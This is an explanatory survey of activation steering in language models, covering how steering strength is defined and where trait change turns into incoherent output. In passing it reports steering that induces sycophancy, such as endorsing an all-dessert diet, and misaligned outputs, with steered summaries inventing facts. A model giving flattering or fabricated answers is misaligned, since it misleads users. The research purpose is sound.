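# Steering Strength and the Line Between a Changed Character and a Broken One

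## Steering strength and the question it raises about character

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs. A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Steering leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a chosen list of numbers to the intermediate results of its computation. The list corresponds to a trait or topic, such as flattery or weddings, and a multiplier called the steering strength, which can take any value, sets how much of it is added. Weak steering shifts the tone of the answers or the opinions in them, and very strong steering produces gibberish. It is unsettled whether anything in between counts as a boundary.

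### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open Meta model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called the token's activation. This list is a vector, an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so an activation has a direction and a length.

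Each layer reads the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, and adds a correction to it. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and chooses the next token from those probabilities. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 13 carries through to the later layers, which use it in their computations.

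### How a steering vector is made

Many researchers suppose that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. If so, subtracting one concept's activations from another's should give a direction from the first concept towards the second. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, tried this with a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They recorded a model's activations on each prompt at one layer and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. When they added the difference to its activations, it continued with a declaration of love.

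A single pair such as "Love" and "Hate" is a noisy source, because the two words differ in more ways than the intended one. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair is a multiple-choice question written out twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of its opposite. In one question, the model is offered a change that would make it use more slang, and "yes" counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. The two texts differ only in the final letter, so averaging the differences across pairs keeps the behaviour and cancels much of the rest.

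Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, build the vector from longer texts. They collect 500 responses that show a trait and 500 that do not, average the activations of each set, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average for the texts with the trait and μ₋ the average for the others. Researchers call v a difference-of-means vector. The steering rule is then

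h ← h + αv

where h is the activation at the chosen layer and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative α pushes away from it. Panickssery and colleagues give an example with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. At α = 2 the model calls this a great idea, and at α = −2 it declines to recommend the diet and brings up sugar and fat.

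Taimeskhanov and colleagues sometimes use texts expressing the opposite of the trait as the second set, and sometimes use whatever the model writes from an empty prompt. Two vectors labeled "joy" can therefore differ in direction and length before anyone picks a strength.

### Why a strength of 5 has no fixed meaning

The model receives the product αv, so α means little without the length of v. Turner and colleagues report that their strengths typically stay below 15. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, swept from 1 to 20. The experiments in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) go up to 5,000 in a Gemma model and 500 in a Qwen model, with the lower Qwen limit compensating for that model's shorter activations at the steered layer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, scale every vector to length 1, so their strength,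 which goes up to 1,000, is the length of what they add.

The meaning of α also depends on where the vectors are added. Activations have different lengths at different depths, and some experimenters steer one layer while others steer many. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports steering sixteen layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. All 313 responses passed the coherence test at strength 1, but only 4 did at strength 5, which is well within the range that Turner and colleagues describe as typical. Experimenters also differ in which tokens they steer. Panickssery and colleagues steer every token after the user's prompt, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer the tokens of the prompt.

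The usual remedy is to state strength relative to the length of the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) argues for this because one fixed α would be a negligible edit at one layer and an overwhelming one at another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average activation length at the steered layer and calls the result η (eta).

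Suppose an activation has length 100 and a steering vector of length 50 is added at right angles to it, so that η = 0.5. The sum has length √(100² + 50²), about 112, and points about 27 degrees away from the original activation. If the steering vector has length 200 instead, so that η = 2, the sum has length √(100² + 200²), about 224, and points about 63 degrees away. At η = 0.5 the activation has hardly grown but has clearly turned, and at η = 2 it points more along the steering vector than along its original direction. The change in direction matters more than the change in length because later layers rescale their input before they use it. Real steering vectors are seldom at exactly 90 degrees to the activation, but two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to it.

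The same arithmetic makes the settings of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen comparable across their three models. The last column assumes a right angle.

| Model | Average activation length | Strongest setting in the main sweep | Relative strength | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 32° |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 400 | 0.52 | 27° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 10 | 0.29 | 16° |

A strength of 10, the top of the range for the Llama model, would turn the Qwen model's activations by less than half a degree.

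Relative strength still depends on how the length of the activations is measured. The Qwen average of 1,577 is taken over the prompt tokens. Over the text the model writes, the average is about 840, so a vector of length 1,000 is a much stronger push there. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) uses a median and leaves out the first token, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* measures each token against its own length. Two papers that both report 0.3 may therefore have steered at somewhat different strengths. Even so, the ratio puts most experiments within an order of magnitude of one another. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a story between calm and storm, tests values from 0.05 to 0.5, and coherence already declines towards the upper end.

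### Trait expression, coherence and capability

Trait expression is how strongly the intended trait shows in the output. The easier way to score it is to ask the model multiple-choice questions and measure the probability it gives to the answer that shows the trait. The more demanding way is to let the model write freely and have a second language model, the judge, grade the text. Panickssery and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 10, and Bas and Novak used 0 to 100.

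Multiple-choice tests and free writing can give different results. Raj chose steering strengths by multiple choice, then had a judge grade free writing from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores followed the expected order, at 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with it added. But hallucination (making things up) scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. This suggests that a vector that works on multiple-choice questions may not work in free writing, though Raj acknowledges that nobody checked the judge against human raters.

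Coherence is whether the output is fluent, consistent and an answer to the prompt. A model usually grades this too. Some experimenters split the score, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, where a judge rates fluency and relevance to the instruction separately, each from 0 to 2. A judge may mark a response as incoherent because it is nasty, which would count a changed character as a broken one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a separate coherence judge for this reason, and the rubric in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) excludes profanity, aggression and tone from the coherence score. That rubric reserves its lowest score for a response that no human could have produced in the context, such as a mechanical loop or a sudden switch of language, which amounts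 to a rough definition of "broken".

Automatic detectors don't need a judge, but they miss some degeneration. The common ones check for loops and unusual output lengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings at which such detectors flagged no degeneration, even though the variety of the model's vocabulary had fallen to a third of normal.

Capability here means accuracy on tasks unrelated to the trait. The standard test is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It needs no judge, but it can miss damage to abilities it doesn't test. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the accuracy loss on MMLU and two similar tests within three percentage points, then tested the models at those same strengths on school mathematics problems. Accuracy on these problems fell by about ten points on average, with a clear fall in 14 of the 56 conditions. The estimate is rough because each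 condition had only 64 problems, but it is enough to show that a steered model can score well on MMLU and still be damaged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues add a broader measure, cross-entropy, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less accurately.

The judges' reliability depends on what they grade. For trait expression, *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between its judge and human experts. *MetaSteer* (2026) finds agreement of about 0.70, on 50 outputs and with a single human rater. For *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two of the paper's authors marked whether they agreed with a judge's fluency scores on 100 texts. They agreed at least 78% of the time when the score was extreme but only 55% of the time when it was in the middle, where any line between changed and broken would have to fall. They saw the judge's score first, which probably made agreement more likely,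 so the true figure for the middle may be lower.

Combined scores make it harder to tell a changed character from a broken one. Yang and colleagues, following an earlier benchmark, also compute an overall score that is zero if trait expression, relevance or fluency is zero. A fluent answer with no trace of the trait therefore gets the same score as a page of gibberish. Studying the boundary requires keeping the three measures separate.

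### Changed or broken

Here, a model's character means the stable pattern of tone, values and preferences in its responses across many prompts. We can use the three measures to describe how steering affects it. The usable range is the set of strengths at which the trait has visibly changed while coherence and capability have not visibly fallen. The breaking point is the strength beyond which most outputs are incoherent by some stated test. Both definitions involve a choice, because what counts as visible depends on the observer and the instrument, and someone has to set the test's pass mark. This raises the question of whether there is a principled line between a changed character and a broken one, or only a pass mark that someone has chosen.

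One answer is that a change inside the model sets the line. At a certain steering strength, for instance, its activations might leave the activation manifold (the region they occupy on ordinary inputs), and the experimenter would discover this boundary rather than choose it. A second answer is that quality declines gradually, and any cut-off reflects how much loss someone will accept, as Raj's three limits of one, three and five percentage points openly do. The third answer puts the line where responses can no longer be understood as someone's. On this view, a rude or gloomy model still has a character, however unlike the original, but a model that repeats one word has none.

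The same question arises in the ethics of human enhancement. Drugs and brain stimulation can also alter a person's temper or convictions by degrees, and at some dose or setting the people around the patient start to describe the patient as damaged rather than changed. The field also has a long-running dispute about the means, in which critics object to any reason-bypassing change, meaning one that alters an agent's dispositions by means other than giving the agent reasons.

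*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's contrast between reading Tolstoy, which may teach someone reasons to be less judgmental, and taking a pill, after which the person "has merely caused their sentiments to alter." Activation steering is more like the pill, since the added vector contains no argument and the model receives no new text. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises a similar objection to a developer deleting an imagined AI's inconvenient beliefs.

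But steering bypasses reasons as much at a strength of 0.05 as at a strength of 2, so objecting to it on those grounds is not enough to distinguish a changed character from a broken one. The best-known defence of such interventions, Thomas Douglas's *Moral Enhancement*, doesn't help either, because it assumes that the treatment has no adverse side effects and so sets aside the question of dose.

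## What happens as the strength is raised

In October 2024 Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, a test of steering at different strengths on one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet. The model is now several generations old, but the experiment is a good place to begin because it measured both opinions and general knowledge over the same strengths. It used features rather than difference-of-means vectors. Features are directions that a separate network picks out as recurring patterns in a model's activations, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts in which it is active. Out of millions of features, Anthropic chose 29 connected with social bias and politics and added them one at a time at strengths between −20 and 20.

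Anthropic tested the model on MMLU at nine of these strengths. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5, a range Anthropic calls the "sweet spot", and fell steeply outside it. To Anthropic's surprise, the same range held for all 29 features. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge. The nine strengths were spread over forty units, leaving wide gaps, so the real edge could lie some way to either side of 5. Anthropic also estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, which made the curves fluctuate even at strengths near zero.

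### Opinions move while test scores hold

Inside the sweet spot, steering changed the model's political answers a great deal. Anthropic gave the model multiple-choice questions about abortion while raising a feature labeled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5, and the share of anti-abortion answers rose by 50%. A feature for left-wing ideologies lowered that share by 47%. Anthropic doesn't say whether these are percentage points, but they probably are, because it describes a fall from 25% of answers to almost none as a 25% decrease. In that case, steering changed about half of the model's answers on abortion while its MMLU accuracy stayed roughly the same.

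Values and preferences are part of character here, so this is a large change of character with no visible loss of capability. The character therefore starts to change before MMLU accuracy drops, and the drop at most marks the point where something else starts to go wrong.

Ordinary instructions can produce a larger swing than this, so a swing of this size is also not a sign of damage. In Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (2024), the supplement to the same study, the researchers told Claude 3 Sonnet which view to hold. The model chose anti-abortion answers 13% of the time when instructed to support abortion rights strongly, and 83% of the time when instructed to oppose abortion in general. An instruction to oppose abortion in all circumstances gave only 68%, so a stronger instruction didn't always produce more of the trait either, though a single prompt for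 each position is too little evidence to generalize from.

Steering one opinion also changed others. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 4%. A feature labeled "gender bias awareness" increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. Turning up one attitude inside the sweet spot may therefore turn up several others. Prompts had similar side effects. Instructions about abortion also changed the answers about immigration.

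### Trait expression rises and then falls

Anthropic measured political opinions only within the sweet spot, so its study doesn't show what happens to a trait at higher strengths. Bas and Novak went higher, steering Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, at strengths from 1 to 20. The 50 behaviours they tested include personas such as pirates and vegan advocates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, style cues such as writing in capitals, and public figures such as Marie Curie.

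Trait expression rose at small steering strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question fell steeply as the strength rose and approached zero at the top of the range.

The trait score probably falls at high strengths because the text breaks down, and a string of repeated words contains no pirate talk for a judge to detect. A low trait score can therefore mean either that the steering was too weak to have an effect or that it was strong enough to ruin the text.

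The curve differed by kind of behaviour. Personas and style cues reached the highest peaks, at modest strengths. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and decayed earlier, and public figures did worst. A few formatting behaviours kept improving as strength increased.

However, Bas and Novak's comparison of steering with prompting gives a different ranking. Steered personality traits average 90.8 out of 100, against 87.9 when the researchers asked the same model for the trait in the prompt. Personas average 67.1 with steering and 88.7 with prompting, and public figures average 51.4 and 89.1. Bas and Novak don't explain why personality traits peak low in one analysis and rank highest in the other, so the order of traits and personas is unreliable. Public figures rank last in both analyses. Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can shift a disposition the model already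 has but can't supply the facts needed to impersonate someone like Marie Curie.

Even the high scores overstate how well steering works. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance, while prompted answers averaged about 88 and 80. Bas and Novak also warn that their judge may give caricatures higher scores, since an exaggerated trait is easier to detect than a believable one.

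Summarization is a stricter test, because anyone can compare a summary with its source. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarized chat dialogues, news and scientific articles. They built difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity and tried strengths from −5 to 5.

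They found the inverted U again for topic. Strengths below 1 had only small effects. The summaries kept closer to the chosen topic as the strength rose to 2, but at 5 both the topic score and the quality of the text fell. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the sentiment score instead rose steadily with the strength. Perhaps a sentiment classifier gives a high score to text with many cheerful words, even if it is incoherent, whereas a topic score falls once the text stops being about anything. If so, the shape of the curve depends partly on what the scorer measures.

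Toxicity hardly changed until the strength went above 2, and by then the text was already poor. Braun and colleagues think the models' safety training kept toxicity low. Steering alone had almost no usable range for this trait, because the strengths that produced toxic text also ruined the summary.

### What a default setting costs

Goodfire, a company that makes tools for inspecting models, offered one called Auto Steer. It takes a request in plain language, such as "be funny", finds the matching features, and chooses how much to adjust each one. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested it at its default settings on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 14 requests and combined each with 171 MMLU questions, three from every subject, and the models had to reason in writing before answering. For comparison, they also ran the questions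 with the requests in the prompt, both with and without Auto Steer, and with no request at all.

| Model | Method | Behaviour (of 5) | Coherence (of 5) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | No request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
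| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced somewhat more of the requested behaviour than a prompt did, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 20 points and halved its coherence. It lowered the larger model's accuracy by 13 points. Prompting caused no measurable loss in either model.

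The losses varied widely between requests. The smaller model answered about 61% of the questions correctly when steered to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive, but 32% when steered to be humorous and 25% when steered to be educational, which is no better than guessing among four options. Asking the model to be educational in a prompt did not cause this loss, so Sprejer and colleagues attribute it to the way steering changes the activations and not to the behaviour itself.

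Some of the drop in accuracy may not reflect lost knowledge. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it wasn't in the required format, and incoherent responses often weren't. Accuracy and coherence were only moderately correlated across individual responses, at about 0.3. Responses with coherence near 1 were correct 30 to 35% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for those at 5. A steered model also has more chances to make mistakes when it has to write out its reasoning than when it only picks a letter.

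These results cover only one strength per request, so they don't show how the effects change as strength rises. Sprejer and colleagues say that a lower strength might preserve accuracy, and that the default may suit the larger model better. Anthropic's results make the first suggestion plausible, since MMLU accuracy held up there despite a large change in opinions, as long as the strength stayed modest. The Auto Steer figures are most useful as a warning that a recommended strength can be well above the level where damage begins.

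### How much steering the useful range allows

The limits in these experiments (5 for Claude 3 Sonnet, 2 for the summaries) are raw strengths, so they can't be compared directly. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found another limit in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used regression to find directions in activation space that track the scores on the Big Five, the standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. The model stayed coherent up to a strength of 0.4 in either direction and wrote gibberish beyond that. They added the vector at every layer, though only at the last token of the input, so 0.4 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 5 either. They found the limit by trial and don't report a coherence curve.

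Within that limit, they gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts ("I am the life of the party") and five typical of introverts, and asked it to pick the five that fit it best. As they raised the strength from one end of the range to the other, its choices shifted from introverted to extraverted. The choices changed in steps, as expected when the model can only swap whole statements, but equal increases in strength did not produce equal changes in the answers.

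In an experiment that added an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the best compromise between mentioning the tower and answering well came at a strength of about half the typical length of an activation at that layer. Well below this strength, the model answered normally and never mentioned the tower. Near it, the model began to mention the tower, but fluency and instruction-following dropped rather abruptly. Above it, the output turned into strings such as "E E E E E". Coherence declined at similar relative strengths in the typhoon-story experiment.

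The best compromise was still poor, with scores of about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimate of one half comes from a single concept in a single small model, with noisy scores from 50 prompts, so it is better to treat it as an order of magnitude than as a constant.

In the same experiment, the effect of a given strength depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced gibberish at strength 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. A strength that breaks the answer to one question can therefore be about right for another, so the breaking point has to be defined over most outputs, and a single figure for a model doesn't show how much it varies between prompts.

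A prompt can also reduce the strength needed. When Braun and colleagues added an instruction that pushed in the same direction as the vector, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reached a given shift in sentiment at a strength of 0.5, compared with about 1.5 for steering alone. At the same strength, though, the combination harmed the summaries more than steering alone did, so the benefit comes from using a lower strength.

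### What failing output looks like

Durmus and colleagues' study is one of the few that print answers to the same prompt at rising strengths. They steer the feature labeled "gender bias awareness" while the model completes the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and".

With no steering, Claude 3 Sonnet gives six completions, some with "she" for the nurse and one with "he". At a factor of 5, the edge of the sweet spot, it gives one completion with "she" and adds that nursing has historically been a female field but that there are many male nurses. At a factor of 12, it opens with a greeting, talks about men going into elementary teaching without mentioning the nurse, and ends with "which is really the opposite of what we see now, in't we?"

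At strength 5, the answer still does what the user asked, but with an added preoccupation. At 12, the model no longer does the task, though most of its sentences are still grammatical. The researchers picked this single prompt to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often steering has this effect.

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of degradation in steered summaries. In the first, which is harder to see, the model invents facts that suit the direction of steering. For example, a summary steered towards positive sentiment may report good news that the article doesn't contain. Steering for sentiment caused this far more often than steering for readability, which mostly changes the wording. In the second stage, at higher strengths, the model repeats words associated with the vector. With the toxicity vector, it often fell into loops of toxic keywords.

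The invented facts are hard to classify as a sign of either a changed character or a broken one. The summary is fluent and answers the request, so a judge given only the summary could rate it fully coherent. An optimistic summarizer might reasonably choose the brighter facts in an article, which would be a change of character, but one that makes up facts can no longer do its job. Braun and colleagues caution that their automatic measures can't fully capture subtle inventions of this kind, so the strength at which they begin is not well established.

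Some of their samples, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama, use much milder settings, combining steering at a strength of 1 with a matching instruction. The text is a news story about the American debt ceiling. Steered towards simple language, the model writes that the country is close to causing "a big economic problem". Steered towards complex language, it tells the same core story in ornate prose, but uses "precipitating", "precipitate" or "precipitous" four times within two sentences. This may be a faint form of the repetition that dominates at higher strengths.

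*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (2026) sorts the final failures into two types. In repetition collapse the model gets stuck repeating itself, and in truncation collapse the answer breaks off early. The paper sets a numerical criterion for each, based on tests of Llama 3.1 8B on seven behaviours relevant to alignment, using the method introduced by Panickssery and colleagues. Both types need measuring because a detector that checks only for repetition would miss an answer that stops early.

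The published excerpts from the Qwen3.5-27B sweep seem to show two kinds of broken output, repetition and stopping early. On the same question, the output at strength 3 begins with one formatting tag repeated four times. At strength 5 it begins with a line-break tag followed by end-of-text markers, so there is almost no answer.

### Whether the collapse is sudden

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, which reports that sweep, counts an answer as coherent if it scores above 50 out of 100. The number of coherent answers fell from 313 at strength 1 to 63 at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. The average coherence score over all the answers fell from 94 to 26 to 4 at the same strengths.

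The paper cautions that these figures don't establish a phase transition, meaning a sudden change of state at a critical value, as when water freezes. The researchers tested five strengths, which were too far apart to distinguish a jump from a steep slope.

At strength 3, a fifth of the answers scored above 50, but the average was only 26, so the other four fifths must have averaged between 8 and 21. The model seems to have produced a minority of acceptable answers and a majority of ruined ones, with relatively few in between. Together with the Eiffel Tower prompts, this suggests that individual answers may collapse quite suddenly while the average over many prompts declines smoothly, because answers to different prompts collapse at different strengths. A smooth average curve is therefore not evidence that each answer degrades smoothly.

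*Generation Collapse* describes the collapse as abrupt and reports that it depends on the behaviour being steered and on whether one steers towards or away from it. Steering only the early tokens of an answer reduced the collapse and kept the intended effect. If that result holds up, part of the damage comes from continuing to steer after the text has already taken the new direction.

### What the curves share and where they disagree

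Strong steering ruined the text in every experiment that used it. Where researchers kept measuring a trait past that point with a scorer that needs meaningful text, trait expression fell too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer a theory that predicts this kind of rise and fall. In the experiments, trait expression peaked before the text was completely ruined, though in the small models quality had already clearly dropped at the peak.

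Studies disagree about whether weak steering causes any damage. In Claude 3 Sonnet, MMLU accuracy stayed flat at low strengths. Llama 8B's summaries also matched reference summaries about equally well for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Bas and Novak found that coherence fell throughout their range, but their lowest strength was 1, so they could have missed a flat range below it. The choice of measure also matters. Braun and colleagues found that a simple count of distinct word pairs detected damage at moderate strengths better than their other measures did, so a flat range on one test may only show that the test is insensitive to early losses.

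The results also conflict on whether all directions share one limit. Anthropic found the same sweet spot for 29 features, but summaries broke down at lower strengths when steered for toxicity than for sentiment, and *Generation Collapse* found differences between behaviours and between the two directions of steering. Anthropic's features came from a single method and covered neighbouring topics, and its strengths were coarsely spaced, so the shared sweet spot could be partly an artifact of the design. The model, the direction or the method could account for such differences. Larger models held up better in both the Auto Steer and the summarization experiments, so size seems to help.

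The first effect of steering appears to depend mainly on what the vector represents. Even at low strength, a readability vector changes wording and a political one changes answers to political questions. The evidence doesn't support an order in which tone changes at small strengths, opinions at larger ones and competence last. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers about abortion shifted within the range where its test scores held, and Llama 3.3 70B changed its account of its own personality at strengths where Frising and Balcells saw little change in how it wrote.

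However, nearly all the evidence that weak steering changes a model's opinions comes from multiple-choice questions, and Raj's results show that a vector can work on those and fail in free writing. Frising and Balcells also found a weaker effect in free writing, with minimal changes when they asked the steered model to describe a difficult decision or deal with an unhappy customer. They judged this by reading the outputs, though, and acknowledge that personality may show only subtly in such tasks. The dessert advice that Panickssery and colleagues obtained at a strength of 2 does show a changed opinion in free text, but it is a single example.

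Frising and Balcells also found that describing a character in the prompt cancelled the steering completely. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the model kept choosing extraverted statements at every strength they tried. If character means a pattern that is stable across many prompts, then a shift that a short description can erase may not be a change of character, even when it moves the questionnaire answers from one extreme to the other.

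## The view that the mechanism draws the line

The experiments described so far scored text after a model had written it. Anyone who holds that the line between a changed character and a broken one is a fact about the model has to find the point where one turns into the other in the computation that produces the text. The best material for this view comes from two 2026 papers. Taimeskhanov and colleagues work out mathematically how steering strength affects a very simple model, then look for the same patterns in real ones. *Why Steering Works*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues, explains the damage by where steering takes the activations.

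### A model simple enough to solve

Nobody has an exact formula for the effect of steering on a full transformer, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a simplified network that other theorists had already studied, the unconstrained features model. Each context (the text so far) has its own activation h, which training can set freely. A matrix W turns that activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, with no layers in between. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

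The training data is just as simple. The vocabulary divides into concepts of equal size, and every token belongs to exactly one. In the paper's example, the concepts are lower-case letters, upper-case letters and Greek letters. A context contains tokens from only one concept, although the next token may come from another. Each token z has the same probability, a, of following any context of its own concept, and a smaller probability, b, of following any other context. For instance, a lower-case "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

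They steer with a difference-of-means vector v, so the steered activation is h + αv. Because the scores depend linearly on the activation, steering adds α times a fixed amount to the score of each token. That amount, apart from a constant that softmax cancels, is

M(z) = (average of log p(z) after contexts with the trait) − (average of log p(z) after contexts without it)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M(z) the log-odds of the token. It is large when the token is much more common in texts that show the trait. For tokens of the target concept it equals log(a/b), which is always positive, and for all other tokens it is zero or negative. Softmax turns an addition to the score into a multiplication of the probability, so the steered model chooses z with probability

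p(z)·exp(αM(z)) ÷ the sum of p(z′)·exp(αM(z′)) over all tokens z′

Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The paper's other results for the simple model follow from this rule.

### An example with three words

Suppose an experimenter is steering a model towards joy as it completes "Today I feel", and the model has only three words to choose from. In this example, which uses invented numbers, "tired" has a probability of 0.70 and log-odds of 0, "glad" has a probability of 0.25 and log-odds of 1, and "ecstatic" has 0.05 and 3. The rule gives the following results.

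| Strength α | "tired" | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful words | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 2.32 |

The probability of "glad" peaks at about 0.31 when α is near 0.65 and then declines, even though the word is joyful and the steering is towards joy, because the multiplier for "ecstatic" grows faster. In general, a token's probability rises while its log-odds are above the average log-odds of what the model is currently likely to choose, and falls once the average is higher. In this example the average starts at 0.40 and passes 1, the log-odds of "glad", when α is about 0.65. More steering always raises the average, so each token's probability has a single peak.

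Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this pattern a bump and prove that nearly every token in their model follows it. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest log-odds, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. They also prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. They take this to suggest a "sweet spot", a range of strengths at which the model favours the target tokens but does not yet concentrate probability on a few of them. The peak strengths vary with context because the starting probabilities differ. This fits the Eiffel Tower experiment, where one prompt needed more steering than another.

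The probability of the target concept as a whole keeps rising as steering gets stronger. In the example, the combined probability of the two joyful words climbs from 0.30 to 0.97, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their model such a curve always rises in an S shape. Their theory predicts a rise and fall only for single words, so the inverted U in trait scores probably comes from the text breaking down.

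The theorem's formula implies that if a concept contains no token with the highest or lowest log-odds, its probability goes to zero under very strong steering in either direction. According to the commentary next to the theorem, the probability of such a concept returns to its unsteered level, but the proof agrees with the formula. A model steered very strongly towards joy therefore stops using words about food or arithmetic, along with all but the most extreme joyful words.

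### The cost near zero

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculate how much worse the steered model predicts its training text. For small strengths, the increase in cross-entropy is

½ × (variance of the log-odds) × α²

where the variance is an average over contexts. In the three-word example the variance is 0.54, so the increase is about 0.27α². The square law only holds near zero. At α = 1 it gives 0.27, but the exact increase is 0.47.

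The increase in cross-entropy has no term proportional to α itself because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, so a small step in any direction raises it very little at first. Doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase. This may explain why experimenters disagree about whether weak steering does any harm. In this model every strength above zero does some damage, but the damage at α = 0.1 is about a sixtieth of the damage at 0.65, and a knowledge test with a few hundred questions would be unlikely to detect it. The result strictly applies only to a perfectly trained model on its training text, so it doesn't rule out that steering could improve a real model at some particular task.

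### Very strong steering in a transformer

A real transformer differs from the simple model in two ways that matter here. The layers after the steered one react to the added vector, and each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show what this implies when α becomes very large. Just before the final scores, the activation is

h + αv + R

where R is everything that the later layers add in response to the steering. Because those layers rescale their input, R cannot grow beyond a fixed size however large α becomes. The term αv has no such limit, so eventually it swamps the other two. The model then rescales the sum one last time, which removes its length and leaves only the direction of v. The scores become the ones that v alone would produce, and they are the same for every prompt.

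If the output no longer depends on the input, more steering can't make it much worse, so the cross-entropy should level off. In the simple model, which has no rescaling, the cross-entropy would keep growing.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for all of these patterns in eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, which they steered towards twelve traits and topics, including joy, evil, sycophancy and mathematics. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. Plotted against steering strength, it formed a U around zero and levelled off at large strengths in all the models.

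For single tokens, the researchers followed the eight that were most probable at α = 200. Most of these rose, peaked and fell, while a few rose throughout. Because the tokens were chosen for doing well at a very high strength, this is a weaker test of what happens to unrelated words. The favoured tokens do include words related to the concept, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy and "brilliant" and "impeccable" for sycophancy. A model approaching this limit would be expected to loop on words associated with the vector, as Braun and colleagues saw in steered summaries. The match was worse when the researchers steered early layers, where the favoured tokens often had nothing to do with the concept.

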